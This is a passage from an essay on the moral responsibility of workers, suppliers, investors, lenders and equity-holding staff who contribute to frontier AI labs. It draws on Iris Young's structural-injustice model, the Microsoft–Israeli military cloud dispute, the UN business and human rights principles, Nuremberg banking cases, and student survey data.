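| Electrician | Can work safely and report faults, but rarely chooses the equipment | Distant, and the same skills would wire a hospital | Little alone, more through a union |
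| Site designer | Large, through cooling, generators and layout | Closer if the site is for training | The plans, before anyone starts building |
| Cloud engineer | Some, through how the site runs | Close if she keeps a lab's training runs going, distant if she maintains shared storage | Can report misuse and refuse some tasks |
| Chip-company executive | Little at any one site | Close, and may supply several labs at once | How many chips the company makes, who gets them and on what conditions |

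The cloud engineer's job title is a poor guide to what she owes. If she spends her days fixing faults in a lab's training cluster, her work is very similar to that of the lab's own engineers, and she has much the same reasons to find out what the lab is building. A colleague with the same title who replaces failed disks for every customer is closer to the payroll clerk.

A chip executive may affect the race between AI labs more than most researchers do, because when chips are scarce, his choice of customers helps decide which lab gets ahead. He therefore shares the burden of proving the race defence. He can't consistently claim to be helping the most careful lab stay ahead while selling to its most reckless rival on the same terms.

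Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% or more and rejects the race defence would say that the executive shouldn't supply chips for training stronger models and the designer shouldn't plan a campus for that purpose. On this view, the electrician has a weaker reason to refuse, and needing a wage may excuse him for taking the job, but he should choose to wire hospitals if that pays as much. Someone who accepts the race defence would ask each of them who the customer is, and a sceptic would ask only how the data centre affects its neighbours.

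### Responsibility without blame

The political theorist Iris Marion Young worked on a similar problem in the clothing trade. Shoppers and retailers are connected to people who sew clothes in terrible conditions in distant countries. They usually don't intend the harm, and nobody can trace a particular worker's injury to a particular shirt. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) argues that shoppers shouldn't be blamed for the harm, but that they can't say it has nothing to do with them.

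She called such cases structural injustice. In them, many people pursue their own goals under accepted rules, and together they put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation while giving others power or plenty. In her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to change it. The responsibility is forward-looking because the injustice is still going on. Meeting it also involves questioning what people treat as normal, such as the fashion industry's habit of spending heavily on advertising while the factories stay unsafe. Finding one factory boss guilty doesn't release anyone else from it. And since no shopper can reform the trade by herself, people can meet this responsibility only by acting together.

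People can share a responsibility but bear different amounts of it. Risse (2011), reviewing Young's book *Responsibility for Justice*, explains that what we can ask of someone depends on their power over the problem, their privilege (how little hardship acting would cause them), their interest in change, and their collective ability (how well they can organise with others). Victims share the responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in change.

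Like the clothing trade, the supply of computing power runs through long chains of contractors who each do ordinary business. Parts of it fit Young's model very closely. Sharma's (2025) thesis on AI supply chains, *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, describes injustice in how the industry obtains minerals and labour. The risk from a future AI system fits less well, because most of the people it threatens are not yet suffering any deprivation from it, and a few executives decide whether to train it. Young's forward-looking model is still more useful than one that only assigns blame after a disaster.

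A unionised electrician wiring a campus for a lab he thinks is reckless has almost no power over what the lab trains. His privilege has grown with the boom, so he can risk more than a man who has been out of work for a year. His interests conflict, since he wants both the wages and a future for his children. His collective ability is by far his greatest strength. According to Jacobin, the construction unions are well placed to make demands of AI companies about safety, job protection and profit-sharing. He could propose that the union's next agreement for a lab's campus require the lab to publish its safety tests. He could also vote against spending union money to defeat rules he thinks are sensible. If his branch outvotes him, he has still done a good part of what Young asks, though she would expect him to keep trying.

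A cloud executive who signs the contract for that campus has a great deal of power, because he can refuse the lab or insist on a right to suspend its computing if it skips agreed safety tests. He can afford to lose his job over it. He shares everyone's interest in surviving, but he also has a strong interest in the revenue. He and his few counterparts at rival companies could organise more easily than a million shoppers, though competition law may require them to involve a government. Under Young's model, he therefore owes far more than the electrician does. He should press for common conditions across the industry, and it isn't enough to say that the lab would have found another supplier.

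### Does this let the powerful off?

The obvious worry is that an executive would much rather hear about shared responsibility than about his own guilt. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes a similar complaint about politics, arguing that Young's model plays down the culpability of American voters, who collectively chose to continue the Iraq war when they re-elected George W. Bush. McKeown (2024), in *With Power Comes Responsibility*, holds that the people with the most power are the most culpable. She distinguishes between structural injustice that nobody intends, injustice that powerful people could relieve but don't, and injustice that they deliberately maintain because they benefit from it.

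Young partly answers this by keeping the ordinary model of blame, which she called the liability model, for people who do wrong directly, such as managers who put output above their workers' health. She avoided blame elsewhere partly because accused people get defensive and point at someone else. Avoiding blame for that reason may help an organiser trying to win over electricians, but it is a poor reason to spare an executive who has read a lab's own warning about existential risk and signs a deal with it anyway. He has made an identifiable decision with a known purpose. If the lab's work is wrong, he can deserve blame for that decision and also have a duty to change the industry.

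McKeown's categories help to mark the difference but are hard to apply to motives. Bufacchi objects that McKeown under-analyses intention, although her account of deliberate injustice depends on it. A chip executive may profit from a dangerous race without wanting anyone to be in danger. I would put him in McKeown's middle group, those who could reduce the harm and don't, which is still wrong.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

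In 2025 some Microsoft staff tried to stop a customer from using the company's data centres in a way they thought was wrong. The dispute was about surveillance and war, not frontier AI risk, but it shows what staff at a general-purpose supplier can and can't do.

Microsoft staff were protesting well before the company acted. Biesecker (2025) reports in *Microsoft hit with worker protest over its sale of AI* that in February the company ejected five employees from a meeting with its chief executive after they protested against its contracts with the Israeli military. On 6 August, the Guardian and two partner outlets published an investigation reporting that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Nation (2025) quotes the investigation's figure of 11,500 terabytes of military data on servers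 in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio.

Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. Buncombe (2025) reported in *USA* that dozens of current and former staff occupied part of its headquarters less than a week later. Seven people then staged a sit-in inside the office of the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four employees who had taken part in the protests, according to LeadDev's *Why did Microsoft just fire employee protesters?* (2025).

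On 25 September Microsoft partly gave way. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told staff that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

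SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the protesters' group, No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision "significant and unprecedented" but said that the vast majority of the military contract remained. SiliconANGLE also cited a Guardian report that Unit 8200 planned to move some of its data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft wouldn't say how it would stop the military from shifting the surveillance to its other Azure subscriptions, according to Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other organisations published a letter asking the company to go further. It isn't clear how much surveillance Microsoft prevented by withdrawing some services from one customer.

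The order of events suggests that the journalism mattered most. Months of protest had not produced this cut, but Microsoft began its review nine days after the article was published, before the occupation. Smith thanked the Guardian and didn't mention the protesters, but he had an obvious reason not to, since they had just occupied his office. His message did acknowledge that many employees cared about the subject. AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* says that the press revelations sparked the decision, amid pressure from staff, shareholders and human rights groups, which seems about right. The protests probably made it harder for Microsoft to drop the matter, but nobody can show that it would have kept the services running without them.

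Microsoft's defence of its customers' privacy also bears on what a cloud company can claim not to know. Smith said the company never looked at the ministry's content. It examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, which were enough to support parts of the story. A cloud company that rents a training cluster to a frontier lab has similar records, and it knows far better what the customer is doing because the lab advertises its work.

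Unlike the Microsoft protesters, an engineer at such a company who wanted to stop a reckless training run could not point to a rule that the customer had broken. She would first need to persuade her employer to put safety conditions in its contracts. She would also need allies at the other cloud companies, because a lab could switch providers.

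## What do investors, lenders and employees with shares owe?

Investors and lenders can also put conditions on what a frontier lab does, preferably before they hand over their money. But most people with money in AI own a few shares, or pay into a pension fund that owns some, and never negotiate with a lab.

### Where the money goes

When a venture investor joins a funding round, she buys new shares from the lab, and her money pays for chips and salaries. If she later sells those shares to a pension fund, the fund pays her and the lab gets nothing. Nearly all trading on a stock exchange is resale of this kind.

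Anthropic's listing in November 2026 included both new shares and shares sold by existing holders. About 956 million of the 980 million shares were new, according to Hindustan Times, and Anthropic received the money paid for those. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it would receive nothing for shares that existing holders sold. The seven founders sold nearly all of the rest, about $280 million worth each, going by the share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Trading then opened at $111.50 a share. If a holder who had paid $83 sold at that price, the holder made a quick profit of $28.50 a share and Anthropic received nothing from the sale.

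Resales do help a company indirectly. With a higher share price, it can raise the same sum by issuing fewer shares, and staff who own shares have more reason to stay. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's share price had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. At that price, Anthropic would have to issue about 228 million shares to raise another $20 billion, compared with 241 million at $83. But a person who buys a hundred shares hardly moves the price. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that even ethical investors acting together raise a shunned company's cost of capital too little to change what it builds, because other investors hold the shares instead.

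That result is less reassuring for someone joining a new funding round, especially if the lab is struggling to fill it. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI first wanted at least $30 billion, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion amid doubts about spending on AI infrastructure. It had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. CNBC later reported that the round totalled $15 billion and that OpenAI was expected to list in 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate $15 billion would cover about four months of losses. An investor who refused to join might therefore have slowed OpenAI slightly. But Anthropic priced its shares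 above the range it had advertised, so other buyers would almost certainly have taken any that one investor turned down.

A lender's money also reaches the lab, or the company that builds for it. An ordinary lender gets back a fixed sum with interest and doesn't share in the borrower's growth, but some of Anthropic's lenders are also its suppliers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes that cover the rent on Anthropic's chips. Anthropic adds the 9% interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so the interest compounds. If the full $42 billion stayed outstanding for five years, the debt would grow to about $65 billion. A lender in that position needs the lab to keep growing and would lose a great deal if the lab stopped for safety reasons.

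### What a vote is worth

Shareholders elect the board at most listed companies, and a small investor can occasionally change a large company by getting its candidates elected. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the oil company's board after persuading big fund managers to vote for its candidates.

Nobody could do that at Anthropic against the founders' wishes. Financial Express reports that the seven founders' joint share carries 50.1% of the votes and each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6%, which gives them about 61% together. The trust chooses most of the directors in any case. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has insulated itself from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it says is best for humanity. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also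 warns investors in its filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to slow down as well as those who want it to hurry. Someone who buys its listed shares therefore can't say she is buying them so that she can vote to make the lab safer.

A large funder can get influence through a contract. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. A funder that can make its money conditional on revenue can also ask for conditions on safety tests. A venture investor with a board seat can do more, because she sees internal reports and takes part in decisions.

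A pension saver in an index fund has the least control. The fund holds every company in a stock market index, usually in proportion to its size, and the fund manager normally casts the votes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that SpaceX's listing would already have tested new rules for admitting companies to indexes by the time Anthropic went public. A saver can therefore become a part-owner of Anthropic without choosing to. If she has $100,000 in a fund and Anthropic makes up 1% of it, she owns about 11 Anthropic shares.

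### Causing a harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in 2011. The principles aren't legally binding, but they're the most widely accepted standard for what companies owe people they may harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses the same scale in its guidelines for multinational companies and extends it to other subjects, such as the environment.

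The scale has three steps. A factory that dumps poison in a river causes the harm. A bank contributes to the harm if it lent the money to build the factory after reading that the plans included no way to treat the waste. If the plans did include treatment and the owner secretly switched it off, the bank is directly linked to the harm through its customer but does not contribute to it.

A company that causes a harm must stop and put it right. One that contributes to a harm must end its own part, use whatever influence it has over the others involved, and help to put things right. A company that is only linked to a harm doesn't have to pay for the remedy, but it should press its business partner to prevent or reduce the harm. If it lacks the influence to do this, it should try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. How quickly it should leave depends on how severe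 the harm is, how much it needs the partner, and whether leaving would make matters worse.

In January 2017 the Thun Group, an informal group of large banks, published a paper arguing that a bank would not normally contribute to harm through its loans, because the harm comes from the customer's activities. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who wrote the UN principles, replied that this was a misreading of them. The UN human rights office agreed with him later that year. It advised that a bank can contribute to harm if it finances a project that will plainly drive people from their homes and doesn't ask for safeguards. It added that a bank that is only linked to a harm may become a contributor if it knows about the harm for long enough and does little. The Thun Group then revised its paper to accept that banks can sometimes contribute.

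Ruggie had the better argument, because on the banks' first reading a lender could study a project, foresee the harm and finance it anyway without owing the victims a remedy. In one case, the Australian bank ANZ lent money to a Cambodian sugar company whose plantation displaced hundreds of families. The families complained under the OECD guidelines, and in 2020 ANZ agreed to give up its gross profit from the loan to help them.

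Small shareholders fall under the standard too, if they are businesses. Norway's oil fund owned less than 1% of the steelmaker POSCO, but in 2013 the country's complaints office for the OECD guidelines criticised the fund's manager for having no strategy to deal with human rights risks at companies where it held a minority stake. Under OECD guidance from 2017, a minority shareholder is usually linked to a company's harms, but may contribute to them if it has real control over management.

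The table applies the scale to a lab that is wrongly endangering people. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Position | Does the money reach the lab? | Influence | Probable place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investor with a board seat | Yes, in a funding round | Large and continuing | Contributes |
| Lender to a data centre | Yes, or it reaches the lab's builder | Large before signing, then limited by the contract | Contributes if it knows the site is for training and asks for no safeguards, otherwise linked |
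| Buyer of listed shares | Only if she buys new shares in the offering | Almost none at Anthropic | Linked, if the buyer is a business |
| Pension saver in an index fund | No | None directly | The fund manager is linked, and the standard doesn't cover the saver |

The principles cover potential as well as actual harms and give priority to the most severe and least reversible. They set no threshold for how likely a harm must be, so an investor still has to judge the risk herself. If she puts the risk of extinction at 1% or more and rejects the race defence, she shouldn't join a funding round or lend for a training campus, even if she asks for safeguards. She has a much weaker reason to avoid an index fund, though she might write to its manager. An investor who accepts the race defence should check that the lab she funds really is the careful one. For an investor who is sceptical of the risk,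 financing a lab is like financing any other software company.

### The banker whom a Nuremberg court acquitted

An American tribunal at Nuremberg had to decide whether lending to a wrongdoer is itself a crime when it tried Karl Rasche, a senior director of Dresdner Bank, with leading Nazi officials. The bank had lent large sums to SS-run businesses that used slave labour. As with the German cases about camp staff, only the court's reasoning is useful here.

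The judges found that Rasche knew what the loans were for, because an experienced banker doesn't lend such amounts without asking. But in April 1949 they acquitted him on this charge, reasoning that a bank sells money as a merchant sells any other commodity and doesn't become a partner in the borrower's business. They wrote that such a loan "may well be condemned from a moral standpoint", but that it could hardly be called a crime.

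The court still convicted Rasche of plunder and of membership in the SS, and sentenced him to seven years in prison. In its opening statement, the prosecution had accused him of helping to plan the seizure of Czech companies and banks. It also said that he procured about 50,000 marks a year from the bank for Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. The judges acquitted him over these payments because nobody had proved that he knew Himmler would use them for crimes. In 1947 another Nuremberg tribunal had convicted the industrialist Friedrich Flick of supporting the SS with similar donations.

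Comparing a lender to a merchant is a weaker defence than it sounds, because merchants can be responsible for what they knowingly supply. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two men to death for supplying poison gas that they knew the SS was using to kill people. A loan is usually less directly connected to harm than poison gas is, since the borrower can spend the money on many things. But a lender who finances a particular training campus knows what its money will build.

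Courts have not settled the matter since. In 2009 a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that two banks had aided apartheid by lending to South Africa's government, but let claims against car and computer makers go ahead. In 2025 a New York jury found the French bank BNP Paribas liable for helping Sudan's former government commit atrocities by giving it access to the American financial system. The bank said it would appeal. A lender to a frontier lab therefore faces little risk under criminal law, but Rasche's judges explicitly left open whether such a loan is morally wrong.

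### Investing in order to do good

Some investors who fear AI invest in it anyway, partly to gain influence. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long warned about AI, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 published an open letter asking all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No lab did, including the two he had backed. He may have affected smaller decisions that outsiders can't see.

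Investors as a group are more likely to push the other way. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Other investors pressed for his return, and within five days he was back. Someone who invests to gain influence has to expect that in a crisis most other investors will want the company to carry on.

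Another reason is to make money and give it away. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that Anthropic's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts could together be worth about $156 billion, or about $144 billion at the later price of $87.64. The estimate leaves out the founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares, which the company describes in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

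Anthropic's early investors and staff have large profits to give away, but that doesn't mean a donor should buy shares now. Today's price already reflects what other investors expect of the company. Unless she knows something they don't, she should expect roughly the same return from equally risky shares in other companies. If she thinks Anthropic does wrong, she may as well invest in those to fund her donations.

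The economist Brigitte Roth Tran argues in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017) that a charity may do best to invest in the companies it opposes, because they prosper just when its work is most urgent. Under this strategy, known as mission hedging, a donor who fears rapid AI progress would hold AI shares so that she has more money for safety work if it happens.

Suppose a donor has $100,000 to invest and will spend the proceeds on AI safety. Fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. An ordinary fund would turn her money into $150,000 either way. AI shares would turn it into $250,000 if progress is fast and $50,000 if it is slow, which also averages $150,000. With the ordinary fund, she would do as much good on average as $300,000 would do in the slow case. With AI shares, she would do as much as $400,000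 would, or a third more.

The result reverses if money is less useful when progress is fast. If each dollar did only a third as much good during fast progress, say because no time remained to train researchers, she would do a third less good by holding AI shares. Charities also can't always spend money quickly. Kumar Garg, who runs a non-profit that matches funders with scientific projects, says "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. AI shares might also crash in the emergency she was preparing for, if a disaster led governments to shut down the labs.

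Mission hedging at least doesn't require anyone to fund a lab. A donor can get much the same protection from buying listed shares from other holders, or shares in chip makers, as from joining a funding round. The harder problem is that owning the shares may bias her judgement. She might start to find reasons to oppose a law that slowed the labs down, because it would make her poorer even though it would make everyone safer.

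### Whose money may a lab take?

Labs also have to decide which investors to accept. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In July 2025, WIRED obtained an internal message in which he told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. "I really wish we weren't in this ..." he wrote, according to The American Bazaar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he also admitted the investment would "enrich dictators".

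His reason was competition. The Gulf states had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought it would be very hard to stay at the frontier without some of that money. This is the race defence applied to raising money, and it has the same weakness.

Amodei also wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on. He is right, since a baker who followed it couldn't sell bread to strangers. But few critics want so strict a rule. A more reasonable one forbids a lab to take money that gives an oppressive government power over it or its technology. Amodei accepted something close to this. He still opposed building the largest training clusters in the Gulf, because governments could use them for military advantage, and he wanted only investments that carried no control. He conceded that a government could still gain soft power over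 Anthropic if the company hoped for more of its money later. He proposed taking what money the company could get without making concessions, and refusing if investors asked for them.

That answer relies on the company staying firm when it needs money most. Anthropic had about $70 billion of computing commitments due within 12 months when it listed, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). A written limit on what any government may own or ask for would be more convincing than a promise in a staff message.

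Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead the next one in February 2026. Nairametrics reports that a group of Emirati investors has also joined OpenAI's latest round. Now that Anthropic is listed, any lawful buyer can get its shares on the exchange without asking the company, but the company receives no new money from such a purchase, so the buyer has much less bargaining power.

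### Staff who own part of what they judge

When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a reader, Adam Scholl, asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity. Scholl thought that, as a basic precaution, anyone whose work might show that a model is unsafe to train further or release should not stand to lose huge sums by saying so. Ideally, he thought, people who assess risk at AI companies would hold no AI shares, though he admitted that this is difficult when AI makes up so much of the stock market.

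An Anthropic employee replied that he holds equity but doesn't think it affects his decisions much. He said he doesn't notice his shares influencing him when he argues inside the company for something that would cost it money. Another reader pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought that his friends, his secure job and the pleasure of knowing company secrets bias him far more than his shares do. He may be right, but having other biases doesn't justify adding one, and he could give up his shares more easily than his friends.

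Carlsmith called Scholl's concern real. If people who influence the trade-off between safety and profit own shares, they lose money whenever they choose safety. He thought this was most serious for the company's leaders. But he could donate the money, and he also wanted security, the freedom to change careers and the means to help his family. He acknowledged that these reasons weren't all altruistic. He decided to accept the equity for now and give it up later if his role or the situation called for it. He also wondered whether labs should pay safety staff the same total amount in cash. That seems better than expecting them to take a large pay cut, which could push good people towards capabilities work.

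Financial auditing offers a precedent. American rules forbid outside auditors to own shares in the companies they audit, because investors can't check whether the shares influenced the audit. The comparison with safety testers at an AI lab is imperfect, because the testers are employees, and a company's internal auditors often do own its shares. It is strongest for the few people whose findings can stop a release.

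Staff often answer that they plan to give much of the money away. One Anthropic employee said he had made a legally binding pledge to give half his shares to charity. He said the company gives three shares for each one that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their equity, and matches later employees' donations one for one, on up to a quarter of theirs. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part. The company pays the match in its own shares, and Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treats it as a cost to the other shareholders.

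Donating shares removes the selfish part of the conflict of interest but can make the conflict larger. Suppose an early employee has 100,000 shares at $87.64 and pledges half. With the match, charities get 200,000 shares, worth about $17.5 million, and he keeps $4.4 million. If he reports a fault that delays a release and the share price falls 10%, he loses about $440,000 and the charities lose $1.75 million. If the charities save lives, a generous employee may find their loss harder to ignore than his own, and that pressure lasts until they sell the shares.

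The founders have the same conflict on a much larger scale. Each has nearly 240 million shares, counting options. A founder who gave away 80% of them would still have a stake worth about $4 billion. Founders can also sometimes keep the votes on shares they give away. Financial Express reports that Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that pay out on a donor's advice.

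An employee who sells her shares doesn't take money out of the lab, because another investor buys them. The main reason to sell is so that she can judge the lab without a financial stake in it, which matters much more for a safety tester than for a payroll clerk. Many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. Until then, a tester can disclose her shares whenever she reports a result that affects a release, and ask someone who owns no shares in the company to check the result.

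## When does taking part deserve blame?

An employee with shares in a frontier lab has a financial reason to think well of its work, but she may still believe in it sincerely. Suppose she thinks that the risk is low or that her company reduces it, but she is mistaken and the work is a serious wrong. She may still deserve no blame, because a person who acts wrongly can have a good excuse, usually that she didn't know or that she had little choice.

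### Mistakes about facts and mistakes about morals

Almost everyone accepts that not knowing a fact can excuse what someone does. Elizabeth Harman's *Does moral ignorance exculpate?* (2011) gives the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee because she thinks it is sugar. If her ignorance isn't her fault, she isn't to blame for poisoning him.

In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), Gideon Rosen argues that ignorance of right and wrong excuses people from blame, as ignorance of fact does. One of his examples is a capitalist who forms his moral opinions with reasonable care and wrongly concludes that his conduct is permissible. Rosen thinks it would be a mistake to blame him.

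Rosen traces fault backwards. Suppose an engineer does harm because she never read her lab's safety reports. On his view, she is to blame for the harm only if she is to blame for not reading them. If she thought reading them was the safety team's job because her manager told her so in her first week, she is to blame for not reading them only if she is to blame for believing her manager. The search for fault can end only at a moment when she knew she was doing wrong and did it anyway. We can rarely be sure there was such a moment, so Rosen concludes that we can rarely be sure anyone is to blame. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), his notes for an early version of the argument, he stresses that someone who doubts blame in this way can still think that much of what people do is wrong.

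Harman accepts the excuse for Anne but not for the capitalist. In her view, blame depends on whether a person cares enough about what matters morally, such as other people's lives. Someone who knows he is endangering others and sincerely thinks this is fine doesn't care about them enough, so his opinion is part of the fault. *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?* (Harman 2017) adds that people who have enough evidence for a fact but don't realise it are excused in some cases but not in others, and that failing to realise a moral truth generally doesn't excuse them.

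The table applies the two views to beliefs that someone at a lab might hold, assuming that each belief is false and that she has looked into it with reasonable care.

| Belief | Kind of mistake | Rosen | Harman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI kills everyone is below 0.1% | Factual | Excused | Excused |
| My lab makes its rivals more careful | Factual | Excused | Excused |
| We may risk everyone's lives without asking them | Moral | Excused | Usually to blame |
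| My part is permissible because someone else would do it | Moral | Excused | Usually to blame |

Rosen's view is hard to accept in full, because it would excuse almost anyone who grew up among people with bad values. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder describe an ancient Roman who enjoys the slaughter at the circus, and they think his false moral beliefs do nothing to excuse him. But Harman's view can seem harsh when careful people disagree. In *Ethics Is Hard*, Harman considers someone who holds a false moral view despite having thought about morality a reasonable amount, and notes that several philosophers would excuse that person. An engineer who has read both Bostrom and Häggström, and sides with Bostrom, may be in that position. If she accepts a 5% risk of extinction out of concern for the 62 million people who die each year, she is hardly indifferent to human life.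 By Harman's test of caring, she seems less to blame than a colleague who has never thought about the people at risk.

Neither view gives much help to someone who knows she may be wrong. A hunter who sees a shape in the bushes and thinks there is a 25% chance that it's a person can't fire and then plead ignorance. The Anthropic researcher who sees around a 25% chance that his work is a horrible mistake can't plead ignorance either. Unlike the hunter, he thinks that holding back would also be dangerous, so his defence has to be that the work was justified on the evidence he had.

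### How a company can make it easy not to know

Ignorance is a poor excuse if a person could and should have found out. If someone at a lab asks her colleagues and nearly all of them think the work is fine, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who object to the work rarely apply for jobs there.

Suppose 1,000 engineers are qualified for a lab's jobs, and half of them think the work is too dangerous. If 50 from that half and 300 from the other half apply, and the lab hires from both groups at the same rate, about 86% of its staff will think the work is acceptable. A new employee could mistake this for the consensus of her profession, which is evenly split. This can happen even if nobody lies to her or discourages questions. She can correct for it by talking to a few well-informed people who turned the lab down.

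Pay and promotion can also discourage people from asking about harm. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States who use generative AI at work or build it into products, and surveyed 303 people in related jobs in several countries. One interviewee said that promotions depended heavily on "shipping stuff", so a person who stopped to look for harm could damage her career. Another trusted that other teams had already approved a tool as responsible. About 77% of survey respondents said that they or their teams were unclear about what responsible use looked like. Only 14% had deliberately tried to attack or misuse a system to find its faults.

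Most of these people don't work at frontier labs, so the figures are weak evidence of how common such habits are there. But they show how a sincere belief that "someone has checked" can spread through a company where nobody has. An engineer can reasonably rely on colleagues if she knows who did the check and has some reason to trust it. If she can't name anyone, she should ask, and if she would lose a promotion by asking, the managers who set up that incentive share the blame for what she doesn't know.

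### Debts, visas and other kinds of pressure

A person who knows that her work is wrong may still have an excuse if refusing would cause her serious hardship. Criminal courts accept a threat of death or serious injury as a defence to many crimes, but they hardly ever accept poverty, and English courts don't accept even a death threat as a defence to murder. We are usually more lenient in our moral judgements, partly because we can blame someone a little without sending her to prison. But there too, the worse the wrong and the larger her part in it, the stronger the pressure has to be to excuse her.

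Suppose an electrician and a researcher both think that a lab is endangering everyone. The electrician has been out of work for eight months, has two children, and is behind on his mortgage. His only offer is to help wire the lab's new campus. The researcher works at the lab, and has two years' pay in savings and offers from a university and a medical software company. The electrician could lose his home if he refuses the job, and he would contribute little if he accepts, so few people would blame him much. The researcher contributes far more, and although she may be more tempted than he is, by leaving she would lose only a higher salary and some shares that she would like but doesn't need.

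The researcher could be under pressure too, so their jobs don't settle the matter. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled foreigners, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. If the researcher also has a sick child whose treatment depends on her employer's health insurance, she has a real excuse for staying until she finds another job. But the pressure excuses only what it forces her to do, not volunteering to lead the next training run or ignoring the university's offer if it comes with a visa and insurance.

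People create some of the pressure to stay in a job themselves. An engineer who buys a house she can afford only on a lab's salary will find it hard to leave. She deserves some sympathy, but less than someone who was already in debt, especially if she had doubts about the work when she signed the mortgage. Fear of dismissal is also a better excuse for carrying out an ordinary task than for staying silent when she could safely have asked a quiet question.

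### How computer science students explain their choices

Students looking for their first jobs face some of these pressures. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, 90 of whom were in their final year or had just finished. When asked to rank what mattered in a job, the full group on average put pay first and ethical concerns last of the six named considerations.

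Abdalla and colleagues then asked about five kinds of harm. Students could choose how far from each harm they wanted to stay, from avoiding the teams directly involved to avoiding the whole company. The table gives the percentages for final-year students and recent graduates. Between 73 and 80 people in this group answered each question.

| Harm | Not a concern | Would avoid teams directly involved | Would also avoid teams that may be indirectly involved | Would avoid the company |
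|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | 47.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Exploitative working conditions | 17.1 | 36.8 | 30.3 | 15.8 |
| Damage to the environment | 21.3 | 45.3 | 24.0 | 9.3 |
| Invasion of privacy | 21.9 | 35.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| Damage to mental health | 26.0 | 34.2 | 16.4 | 23.3 |

For every harm except military use, more than half of the students would avoid certain teams but still apply elsewhere in the company. They seem to think that what their own team does matters much more than what the company does. Kutz would say that many of them would still be taking part in the harm, while Lepora and Goodin would ask how much the team they joined contributes to it. The students' answers can't settle that dispute, and a student who wants the job has a reason to prefer the more lenient view.

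Some students in the survey had applied to companies linked to harms that concerned them. They were given examples of the companies' conduct and asked whether they had known about it. In 45 of 72 answers, the student had known about at least some of the examples, so ignorance explains only a minority of these applications. Only 55% of the students with such a conflict said they were now less likely to apply.

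The students' explanations include most of the excuses that people at frontier labs use. Some said that the company would just hire someone else, or that managers and lawmakers were responsible. About a fifth said that prestige and pay outweighed their concerns, and a similar number thought it impossible to avoid companies that did such things. Canadians more often described desperation. One respondent's answer was "will take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". Americans more often talked about rewards, and one said that applying would depend on how much the company would pay for their morals. If both are telling the truth, only the student facing homelessness has much of an excuse.

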